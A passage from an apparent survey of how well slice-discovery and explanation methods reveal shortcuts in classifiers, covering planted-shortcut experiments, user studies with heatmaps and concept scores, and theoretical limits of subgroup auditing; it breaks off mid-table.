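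Konforti and colleagues' published accuracies also allow a rough estimate of what a random list of errors would score on the birds. One concept network misclassified about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and about 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Ten random errors from each class would score 0.79 for landbirds and 0.28 for waterbirds, an average of 0.53. On that network, CB-SLICE (0.83) and Domino (0.62) scored higher than the list. GEORGE (0.18), HiBug2 (0.25) and Spotlight (0) scored lower, so a developer would have done better to read random errors.

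Scores from different papers are hard to combine. In their tests of GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the same bird dataset. Konforti and colleagues changed the validation data to match the training data, so only 44 of the 819 waterbirds were on land, and they set Domino to form four groups instead of its usual 25. Either change could have lowered Domino's score in their tests.

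Zhang and colleagues also report a perfect score for FACTS and for GH-ESD itself on the birds, so this dataset can no longer separate the better methods. Scores still differ on NICO++, a collection of photographs with many kinds of background. Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, FACTS between 0.56 and 0.62, and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on how strongly the researchers tied each class to one background.

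*ConceptScope* (2025) uses the name precision-at-10 for a different measure. For each suspected attribute, it takes the ten test images that the method rates most likely to contain the attribute and calculates the fraction that do. A method could score 1.0 by recognising an attribute, such as a beach, without finding any errors.

In most of these comparisons, the method that the paper introduces scores highest. The settings, the number of groups and the choice of data can change a score so much that a lead of 0.1 in the paper introducing a method is weak evidence that it will do better on another model.

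### Beyond the top ten

A group can score well on its top ten pictures even when most of its pictures don't belong to the planted slice. On the ordinary bird network, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the pictures in the matching groups belonged to the planted slices. This matters a great deal if a program retrains the model on the whole group, though it may not matter to a person who looks at only ten pictures.

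The repair experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest the same. On the celebrity faces, Domino and FACTS both had a precision-at-10 of 0.90. When the team retrained the classifier's last layer, accuracy on the worst group was 83% using Domino's slices and 60% using those from FACTS.

### Failures that are hard to plant

Researchers need a label for a slice to plant it, so these experiments leave out failure groups that have no clear description. The subsets that OODSelect found, on which better models tended to do worse, are an example. The experiments also plant only a few slices. Discovery rates fell when the number of weak spots rose from one to three, and a large model trained on real data could have far more.

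Zhang and colleagues tested methods on GESD, for which three experts described the errors of real object detectors. FACTS scored only 0.28, although part of the drop came from adapting it from whole images to a task with many objects per image. When HiBug2 and GH-ESD used the same language model, HiBug2 nearly matched GH-ESD on the top five examples (0.77 against 0.78) but fell behind on the top 20 (0.52 against 0.66). These slices are more realistic than mislabelled drawings, but they still include only failures that people had noticed and could describe.

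All of these tests also need a model that makes errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues discarded any network without a clear drop in accuracy, so they would not have tested any method on a model whose shortcut always gave the right answer. Their strongest planted correlations were about as strong as the one between drains and collapsed lungs in the invented hospital, where 60 of 1,000 films don't fit the pattern.

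## Experiments with planted shortcuts and explanation methods

Researchers have also planted shortcuts to test explanation methods, which don't depend on a model's errors. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested whether attribution maps, concept scores and rankings of influential training examples would reveal the shortcuts to someone who didn't know what to look for.

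Their classifiers predicted the stage of bone development from children's hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted signals were a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class, so the tag, for example, went onto hand X-rays in the "pre-puberty" class.

### Certifying that a model relies on the signal

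To check whether a model had learned a signal, the team calculated a *spurious score*. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the marked class, then measured the share that switched to that class. If 180 of 200 X-rays switched to "pre-puberty" when the tag was added, the score would be 0.9. A model counted as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

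The score meets the strict definition of reliance because only the signal in the image changes. However, it limits the test to models that depend on the signal heavily or hardly at all. A model that uses a cue weakly, as the aeroplane classifier used the padding at the edges of photographs, might count as normal because the cue would rarely change the predicted class.

### Comparing attribution maps

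All four attribution methods in the study build on the gradient. One uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages it over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

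- *Known signal*: a spurious model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern*: a spurious model's map of an image without the signal, compared with a normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because the defective model looks healthy.
- *False alarm*: a normal model's map of an image with the signal, compared with a spurious model's map or with the ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map seems to show a reliance that doesn't exist.

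The table gives results for the hand X-rays, using the ideal map for the false alarm measure.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
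| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps highlighted a tag that the model was using, but they also tended to highlight a tag that the model ignored. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, slightly higher than the spurious model's 0.71. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks often fail to show which features the networks use, which might explain such results.

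The results for stripes resembled those for the tag, but the maps mostly failed to show the blur. The size of that failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't define the measure used in that table, but its name suggests a comparison with the ideal map.

### Concept scores and influential training examples

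TCAV, the concept method in the study, requires the user to supply example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. A linear classifier learns to separate their embeddings from those of other images, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then measures how much a small step in that direction changes the class score.

TCAV scores revealed the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied these as concepts. The scores did not reveal reliance on blur, even though the researchers supplied that concept too. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps, since its scores correctly indicated that the normal models did not use the signals.

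To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, the team looked only at concepts a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. The significance test could have missed a real difference, but there was no difference clear enough to make a user suspicious.

A related method, ACE, is meant to work without a suspected shortcut to test. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

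The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the model's loss for one test image. When the test image contained the signal, a spurious model's top-ranked training images contained it more often than a normal model's did. This was true of all three signals, including blur. The user still has to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the training images share with it.

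One standard measure of such rankings, the share of top training images that belong to the same class as the test image, could mislead the user. A high share is supposed to indicate sensible reasoning, but the share rose when the model relied on a planted signal, because the signal links images of the same class.

### When the inspected images contain the signal

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't reliably reveal an unknown signal. For attribution maps, they base this conclusion on the cause-for-concern measure, which uses only images without the signal. An attribution map divides a score among the parts of an image, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The measure therefore tests whether the model's reliance on the signal affects the map in some other way.

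But a signal can be in the data without the developer knowing about it. If every pre-puberty X-ray carries the tag, the first map the developer opens for that class will show it. If a fifth of the images carry it, as with the horse photographs, ten randomly chosen maps have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. For a cue in one image out of 100, that chance falls to 10%, and the developer would need to view about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it.

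In these cases, the known-signal results are more relevant, and for tags and stripes they are fairly encouraging. Because of the false alarms, a highlighted tag is only a possible shortcut, but the developer can test it by pasting it onto other images and calculating a spurious score. The developer must first notice the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues examined whether people do so in a separate user study.

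The pessimistic conclusion is much stronger for blur, because the maps failed to show it even when it was present. The conclusion also holds for a developer who receives a finished model without its training data, as in the paper's motivating example, where an engineer receives an arthritis model that relies on a hospital tag. If none of the engineer's X-rays have the tag, no attribution map of them can highlight it.

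The values for images without the signal are also hard to interpret. For three of the four attribution methods, the tag results ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale. So the spurious and normal models' maps differed, but two normal models might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. A developer with only one model would also have no second model to compare it with.

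### Traces that a program can detect

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain traces of a planted shortcut by replacing the human user with a classifier. The classifier receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a model with a planted shortcut or from a clean one. Its accuracy is the explainer's score, and 50% means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

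In theory, the classifier's lowest possible average loss, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The trained classifiers were often not accurate enough for their loss to give a good estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

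They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image as the shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for the square cue on images without the square. The "marked class" is the class whose training images had the square.

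| Type of explanation | dSprites, marked class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, marked class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Influential examples | 93.7% | 86.0% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 64.5% | 57.8% | 53.2% | 56.2% |

On 3dshapes, the program identified the shortcut models perfectly from maps in which a person could see nothing wrong. Explanations of unrelated images can therefore contain information about a model's reliance on a cue, which is compatible with the finding that people can't find that information there.

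The classifier also doesn't provide a way to find unknown shortcuts, because it learned from 70 models with the same planted cue, and a developer would need to know the cue already to produce such models. The traces might also come from other effects of training on altered images, rather than from reliance on the cue. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on models that use squares and stripes, then see whether it recognises models that use noise.

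Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the cause-for-concern measure because it does not separate perfect explainers from useless ones. They tested it on ideal maps, which highlight the stripe or the place where it would have been, and on maps of pure noise. The measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own classifier reached 82.3% with the ideal maps and 51.2% with noise.

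This is a serious problem for the measure, but it may have been less severe in the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues found values close to 0 when they compared random images, whereas Cardozo and colleagues' random maps scored as almost identical. SSIM depends on how the values in a map are scaled, which could account for the difference.

### SpRAy with ten counterexamples

SpRAy, which groups attribution maps by similarity, is meant to find a cue without anyone naming it. Delzer and Bender used it for the harder task of labeling every training image by whether it contains the cue, because many methods for repairing a model require those labels.

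Four of the five datasets had an artificially strengthened correlation between a cue and the class, and each came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in 50% of one class and 2% of the other. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each rare group (eight for training and two for validation). The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural correlation between follicle size and growth stage.

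SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table shows how many images it put in the rare groups, where the cue points to the wrong class, and how many of those images belonged there. The counts are calculated from the published group sizes and percentages.

| Dataset version | Cue | True members | Labelled as members | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
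| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast of a hospital's images | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Size | 239 | 237 | 162 |

The count for breast tissue looks better than the overall result. In the other class, where the two hospitals' images were equally common, only about two thirds of the labels were right, and guessing would get half right. For the symmetric version, SpRAy separated the hospitals in only one of the two classes. It gave no usable labels for the asymmetric version of the smiling faces task, or for either version of a task in which gender predicted blond hair.

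Delzer and Bender attribute the failure to several causes. Gender shows in many small features, such as a beard, makeup or the shape of the eyebrows, so the maps shared no single pattern. The watermark was present in every face photograph and varied continuously from faint to bold, whereas the copyright tag on the horse images was either present or absent. Ten varied images may also be too few to form their own group.

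SpRAy also grouped some images by cues that nobody had planted. A few tissue images, all in the same class, had a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the colour cast did. Images of blond and dark-haired people separated by background colour instead of gender. A labelling test counts these groups as failures, but they could be real shortcuts. Nobody checked whether the models relied on the bar or the background.

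The successes also depended on knowing the cue in advance. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many settings, and the best network layer differed between datasets. One plotting method often split the largest group into several pieces, which a person could mistake for separate strategies. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could reproduce their results.

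Poor labels can make a repair much less effective. A method that penalises a model's sensitivity to the cue raised average accuracy across the four groups of smiling and unsmiling faces from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. Each rare group had only two validation images, which made it hard to choose the best settings, and wrong labels made that choice even less reliable.

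### Planted sounds

Audio experiments are a useful check on these results because the cue is located in time instead of in an image. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they trained one model on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without it.

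Their method works as follows:

1. It silences different 100-millisecond pieces of a clip and estimates how much each piece affects the classifier's answer.
2. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest.
3. Six audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text, describe what remains.
4. A language model turns the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts that don't apply to the other classes.
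5. The method reports a concept only if descriptions from at least three of the six models produce it.

The team counted a shortcut as learned if the model did significantly worse on clips without the planted sound. The table gives the average of the share of target clips the model recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected.

| Target and planted sound | Trained with it: present / absent | Trained without it: present / absent | Concept reported |
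|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | None |

Four of the five models learned the shortcut, and the method clearly identified it in three of them. For birds, the method gave the vague answer "continuous sound", but a person could recognise the wind by listening to the clips. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, led to the right concept in all ten cases, including wind. The method discarded this more precise answer because it required three audio-language models to agree, though a developer couldn't have known beforehand which one to trust.

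The evidence of reliance is less direct than a spurious score because the clips with and without wind are different recordings. Even the model trained without wind did 8.3 percentage points better on the windy bird clips, so almost half of the 17.6-point gap for the other bird model may have come from the choice of clips.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their test made false alarms unlikely. The clips used to explain the clean models didn't contain the planted sounds, so there was no laughter or speech to report. The dog model is the only real test, because it was trained on clips with clocks but didn't learn to rely on them, and the method correctly reported no clock. A harder test would be to explain the clean models using clips that contain the planted sound, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag.

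The clean applause model also produced the concepts "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute the first to music cut off abruptly and the second to a burst of clapping mistaken for an explosion. They suggest that such unexpected concepts can reveal real shortcuts in the data. Someone would have to remove the sounds and rerun the model to tell whether these two concepts reflect shortcuts or are false alarms.

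### Properties of the shortcuts that were found

These experiments usually changed several properties of a cue together, so they can't fully separate the effects of each. Visibility seems to matter most when a person reads attribution maps. The maps revealed tags and stripes but not background blur, even though the blur is easy to see. A map shows where a cue is but doesn't identify which property of that place mattered.

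A cue confined to one place is easier to spot on a map, but a method can sometimes find one that isn't. In the Squares dataset, SpRAy used relevance from inside the network to label background brightness almost perfectly, even though the brightness filled the whole image. SpRAy handled the watermark badly even though it sat in one corner.

Simplicity explains that difference better. The brightness cue also varied continuously, but it was obvious and the images contained little else. SpRAy performed worst on cues made of many parts, such as gender. Lee and colleagues describe a similar limit for sparse autoencoders.

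How often a cue appears in the training data affects whether a model learns to rely on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which some training pictures of dogs had a coloured patch in the corner. As the share of dogs with the patch increased, the model became less accurate on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, as would be expected if it relied on the patch. A frequent cue also appears on more of the maps a developer opens. Grouping methods, however, need enough images without the cue to form a second group, and Delzer and Bender's data often had only ten.

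## How people do when they use the tools

With most discovery tools, the last step is for a person to look at a few examples and decide what the model is doing. The person may overlook a shortcut that the tool has highlighted, or see a pattern in a group of errors that doesn't hold for other inputs. Researchers have tested this step by giving people a model with a known fault, or by checking people's conclusions against the model's behaviour.

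### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known of these tests is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. LIME approximates a classifier near a single input with a much simpler model, and uses that model to show which parts of the input mattered most. The researchers deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

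The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two wrong answers were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

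| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway. The study also didn't include a classifier that ignored the background, so it can't show how often people would wrongly blame the background. The two mistakes were also strong hints, which a developer wouldn't get from a shortcut that always leads to the right answer.

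The same paper describes an experiment with a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" scored 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects, partly because it relied on message headers and authors' names. Crowd workers with no machine learning background saw the words that most affected the classifier's predictions for ten messages and marked the ones to remove. They knew they were looking for bad words, but nobody had told them which words were bad. After three rounds of removal and retraining, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier did much better on the websites.

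### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations with 200 people, after their computed measures had cast doubt on using explanations to find unknown signals. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that there might be spurious signals and did not warn the other group.

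Participants saw a classifier's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Healthy model, unwarned | Faulty model, unwarned | Healthy model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
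| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't warned, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, each a statistically significant difference from the control group. With heatmaps and concept scores, the healthy model's rating stayed at 4, so these may have helped people tell the two models apart. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues rightly don't count it as a rejection. The influential training images lowered both models' ratings to 3, which suggests they made people more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

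Among people who were warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. This may be because TCAV attaches its scores to named concepts, while users of a heatmap have to work out what the bright area means. The warning didn't help people who saw only predictions. It lowered their rating of the healthy model and left their rating of the faulty one at 4.

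Ratings also measure discovery only indirectly, because someone can notice a fault and not mind it. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some of the people who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have spotted the signal.

### A grid of pictures as the baseline

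In their main study, Sixt and colleagues asked 240 crowd workers directly which properties a classifier used. The classifier distinguished two kinds of invented animal, Peeky and Stretchy, by the position of their legs. The training data also contained weaker hints in the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks. The researchers measured how much each property mattered by redrawing animals with only that property changed. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the classifier's answers, changing the colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the shape flipped 3.9%.

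One group of workers saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The others saw either counterfactuals or automatically extracted concepts. The grid worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people judge some properties more accurately. The workers marked properties on a list as relevant or irrelevant, so they never had to come up with candidate properties themselves. Sorting pictures this way takes almost no work, so developers should use a more elaborate explanation only if it works better than the grid.

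### Descriptions checked against the model

For slice discovery, the most informative study is *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). It used the natural errors of an ordinary model that detected objects in everyday photographs, and checked whether the conclusions people drew from those errors were true. The study covered errors on aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

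Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the model's errors, and the students didn't know which. For each group, they described where the model did badly, which produced 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to find candidate pictures and picked out up to 40 that fit. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical pictures of the object. They found enough pictures to test 136 hypotheses, of which 51% were correct.

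| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The test understated the uncertainty because it treated every hypothesis as a separate observation, although each student wrote 12 and three students described each group. The check may also have favoured Domino, because it used CLIP to find pictures and Domino groups pictures by their CLIP embeddings.

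Students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, but groups that were easy to describe did not lead to more correct hypotheses. When the description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect, as Plumb and colleagues had warned, that an algorithm that searches for errors may show only the failures from a kind of picture the model usually handles well and leave out the correct answers.

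The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

Even the check's result depends on which pictures a group is compared with. The model found broccoli in 88% of the typical pictures but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. If it found broccoli in 65% of a group's pictures, the group would count as a failure by the first standard but as better than average by the second. The researchers preferred the first because CLIP tends to retrieve clear views, so the pictures it finds for a hypothesis are easier too. Comparing with all pictures of the object lowered the share of correct hypotheses from 51% to 37%, and another way of retrieving pictures raised it to 68%. Domino ranked first and random errors ranked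 last each time.

Two tools from 2025 had weaker tests. For one of them, HiBug2, Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners whether they preferred it or its predecessor. If the two versions were equally good, all four would still choose HiBug2 about one time in 16. A preference for a tool also doesn't show that the conclusions people reached with it were right.

*VISLIX* (2025) describes experts exploring the errors of a car detector. One expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the group included five false detections and eight missed cars. The detector's precision in this group was 0.38 and its recall was 0.27, which corresponds to three correct detections. The expert concluded that snow, branches and poor visibility could cause failures. This is plausible, but the expert had set the slider to include errors, so the figures don't measure how well the detector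 finds cars in snow.

### Perfect heatmaps and an unknown rule

If people fail to find a shortcut with a heatmap, the heatmap may be wrong or they may have misread it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by simulating an AI with a known rule. The AI sorted wavy curves into two classes according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The curves had many other peaks and valleys, so people needed the heatmap to know which one counted.

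Two hundred online participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, and then described the pattern they thought it used. The researchers shifted the heatmaps by different amounts, so that 55% to 100% of the highlighted area covered the correct stretch of the curve.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct predictions | Named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
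| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted almost every answer correctly, while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Only about a quarter named the pattern. Many described something else, such as a trend in the curve or the position of the highlighted part. The typical participant spent only 12 minutes on an unfamiliar task, so a patient investigator might do much better.

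### Details that reassure people

Additional information can make people less suspicious of a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 crowd workers a model that predicted who would pass the US bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone would pass.

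Nobody told the workers about the rule. One group saw only eight candidates' profiles with the model's decisions. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. The extra information was accurate but didn't reveal the rule. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No one described the rule fully. People with the most information trusted the model more than those with the least, and they agreed with its predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups.

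The researchers chose the extra details to distract people, so the result doesn't mean a real discovery tool would have this effect. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with informative displays. In studies with 818 non-experts, displays that explicitly showed each feature's effect helped people understand a biased model. People then saw more bias in it and trusted it less. However, the questionnaire asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", which suggested the fault to anyone who had missed it.

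### Students, crowd workers and expert auditors

Fifteen students were enough to show that the tool can lead users to a false conclusion by showing them a coherent group, but too few to measure how often this matters. Experts can probably be misled too, because a radiologist can't use medical knowledge to work out which correct answers the algorithm left out. The study's percentages are much less likely to hold for experts.

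Expertise should help more with recognising a cue, as when dermatologists described edited skin photographs. Crowd workers' failures with invented animals or unlabelled curves are weak evidence about this ability, because the researchers chose those materials so that nobody would have relevant knowledge.

The evidence from clinicians is mixed. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to irrelevant cues, such as low bone density, did not help them regain the lost accuracy. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* summarises a study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, but incorrect AI help did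 not mislead clinicians.

The clinicians in both studies had to diagnose patients, whereas an auditor's job is to question the model, usually with more time and the ability to run tests. Most participants in the discovery studies could only look at what the researchers showed them. One of Johnson and colleagues' students asked for a way to retrieve other pictures while writing a description, to check how good the description was.

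## What theory says can and cannot be found

Better algorithms or more patient users could fix many of the failures described so far. Others are provably unavoidable for any tool that works from the same information. The proofs depend on assumptions, though, and a developer can often get around a limit by asking a narrower question or collecting more data.

### Searching every subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so an audit that checks race and gender separately finds nothing wrong, even though the classifier rejects every black woman.

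Checking every combination solves this problem for two attributes but not for 30. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3³⁰ possible groups, or about 200 trillion. The main obstacle is computing time, since the number of examples needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a faster search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, an algorithm has to find a rule that predicts labels better than guessing, provided a sufficiently good one exists in a fixed family of rules. None of the rules has to fit the data perfectly. The proof converts each problem into the other, using this measure:

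unfairness = group's share of the population × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

If a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them, the unfairness is the group's share times the gap in acceptance rates, or 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A rule that tries to predict the classifier's decisions by guessing "accepted" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else is right for 80% of the group and 57.5% of the others, or 62% overall. When the classifier accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy of such a rule is always 50% plus twice the unfairness. (If the group's acceptance rate is below half, the rule predicts "rejected" for the group and "accepted" for everyone else.) An algorithm that finds unfair groups can therefore be used to find rules that beat guessing, and vice versa.

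The proof also covers one kind of error slice, a group with an unusually high false-positive rate, because accepting anyone whose correct label is "reject" is an error.

Under standard assumptions about computing, no algorithm can solve weak agnostic learning in a reasonable time on all datasets, even for simple families of rules such as combinations of attributes. But this limit applies to the worst case, and auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning on each dataset separately. So if an ordinary learning method can predict the classifier's decisions on a particular dataset, it can also find an unfair group there. Kearns and colleagues successfully used linear regression to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a crime dataset.

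If such a method finds a group, anyone can check it by counting. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because these methods come with no guarantee, as Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) point out in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*. The paper provides a guarantee for a special case, in which the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution and each group lies on one side of a flat boundary through the average. Its algorithm gets within any fixed margin of the worst group's unfairness in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes).

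Huang and Juba (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that even in this case, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve a margin that shrinks slowly as the number of attributes grows. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe. Every group in this case contains half the population, so the search can be hard even when the groups are large.

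Slice discovery tools usually avoid the problem by searching a smaller family of groups. PRIME, for example, combines at most four tags, which leaves 31,930 combinations to check when there are 30 tags. A program can check all of these, but it will miss a failure that appears only when five tags occur together.

### Groups that fail by chance

Even a complete search can return groups that are not real failures. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate, and a search finds a slice of 50 examples with 10 errors instead of the expected 2.5. If the slice's true error rate were also 5%, the chance of at least 10 errors would be about 0.00016. This would be very strong evidence of a real failure if someone had chosen the slice before the search.

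It is weaker evidence if the search examined 1,000 slices. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false alarm among m independent tests as

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

where α is the chance of a false alarm in each test. With α = 0.00016 and m = 1,000, the result is about 15%. So even if the model's errors were completely random, roughly one search in seven would find a slice at least this bad.

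The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance below 5%, each of the 1,000 slices must pass a threshold of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. The slice with 10 errors misses the threshold, though one with 11 would pass. The correction also makes it easier to miss real failures. The table shows how many errors a slice of 50 needs to pass, and how often a slice with a true error rate of 20% would pass.

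| Slices tested | Threshold | Errors needed | Chance of detecting a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
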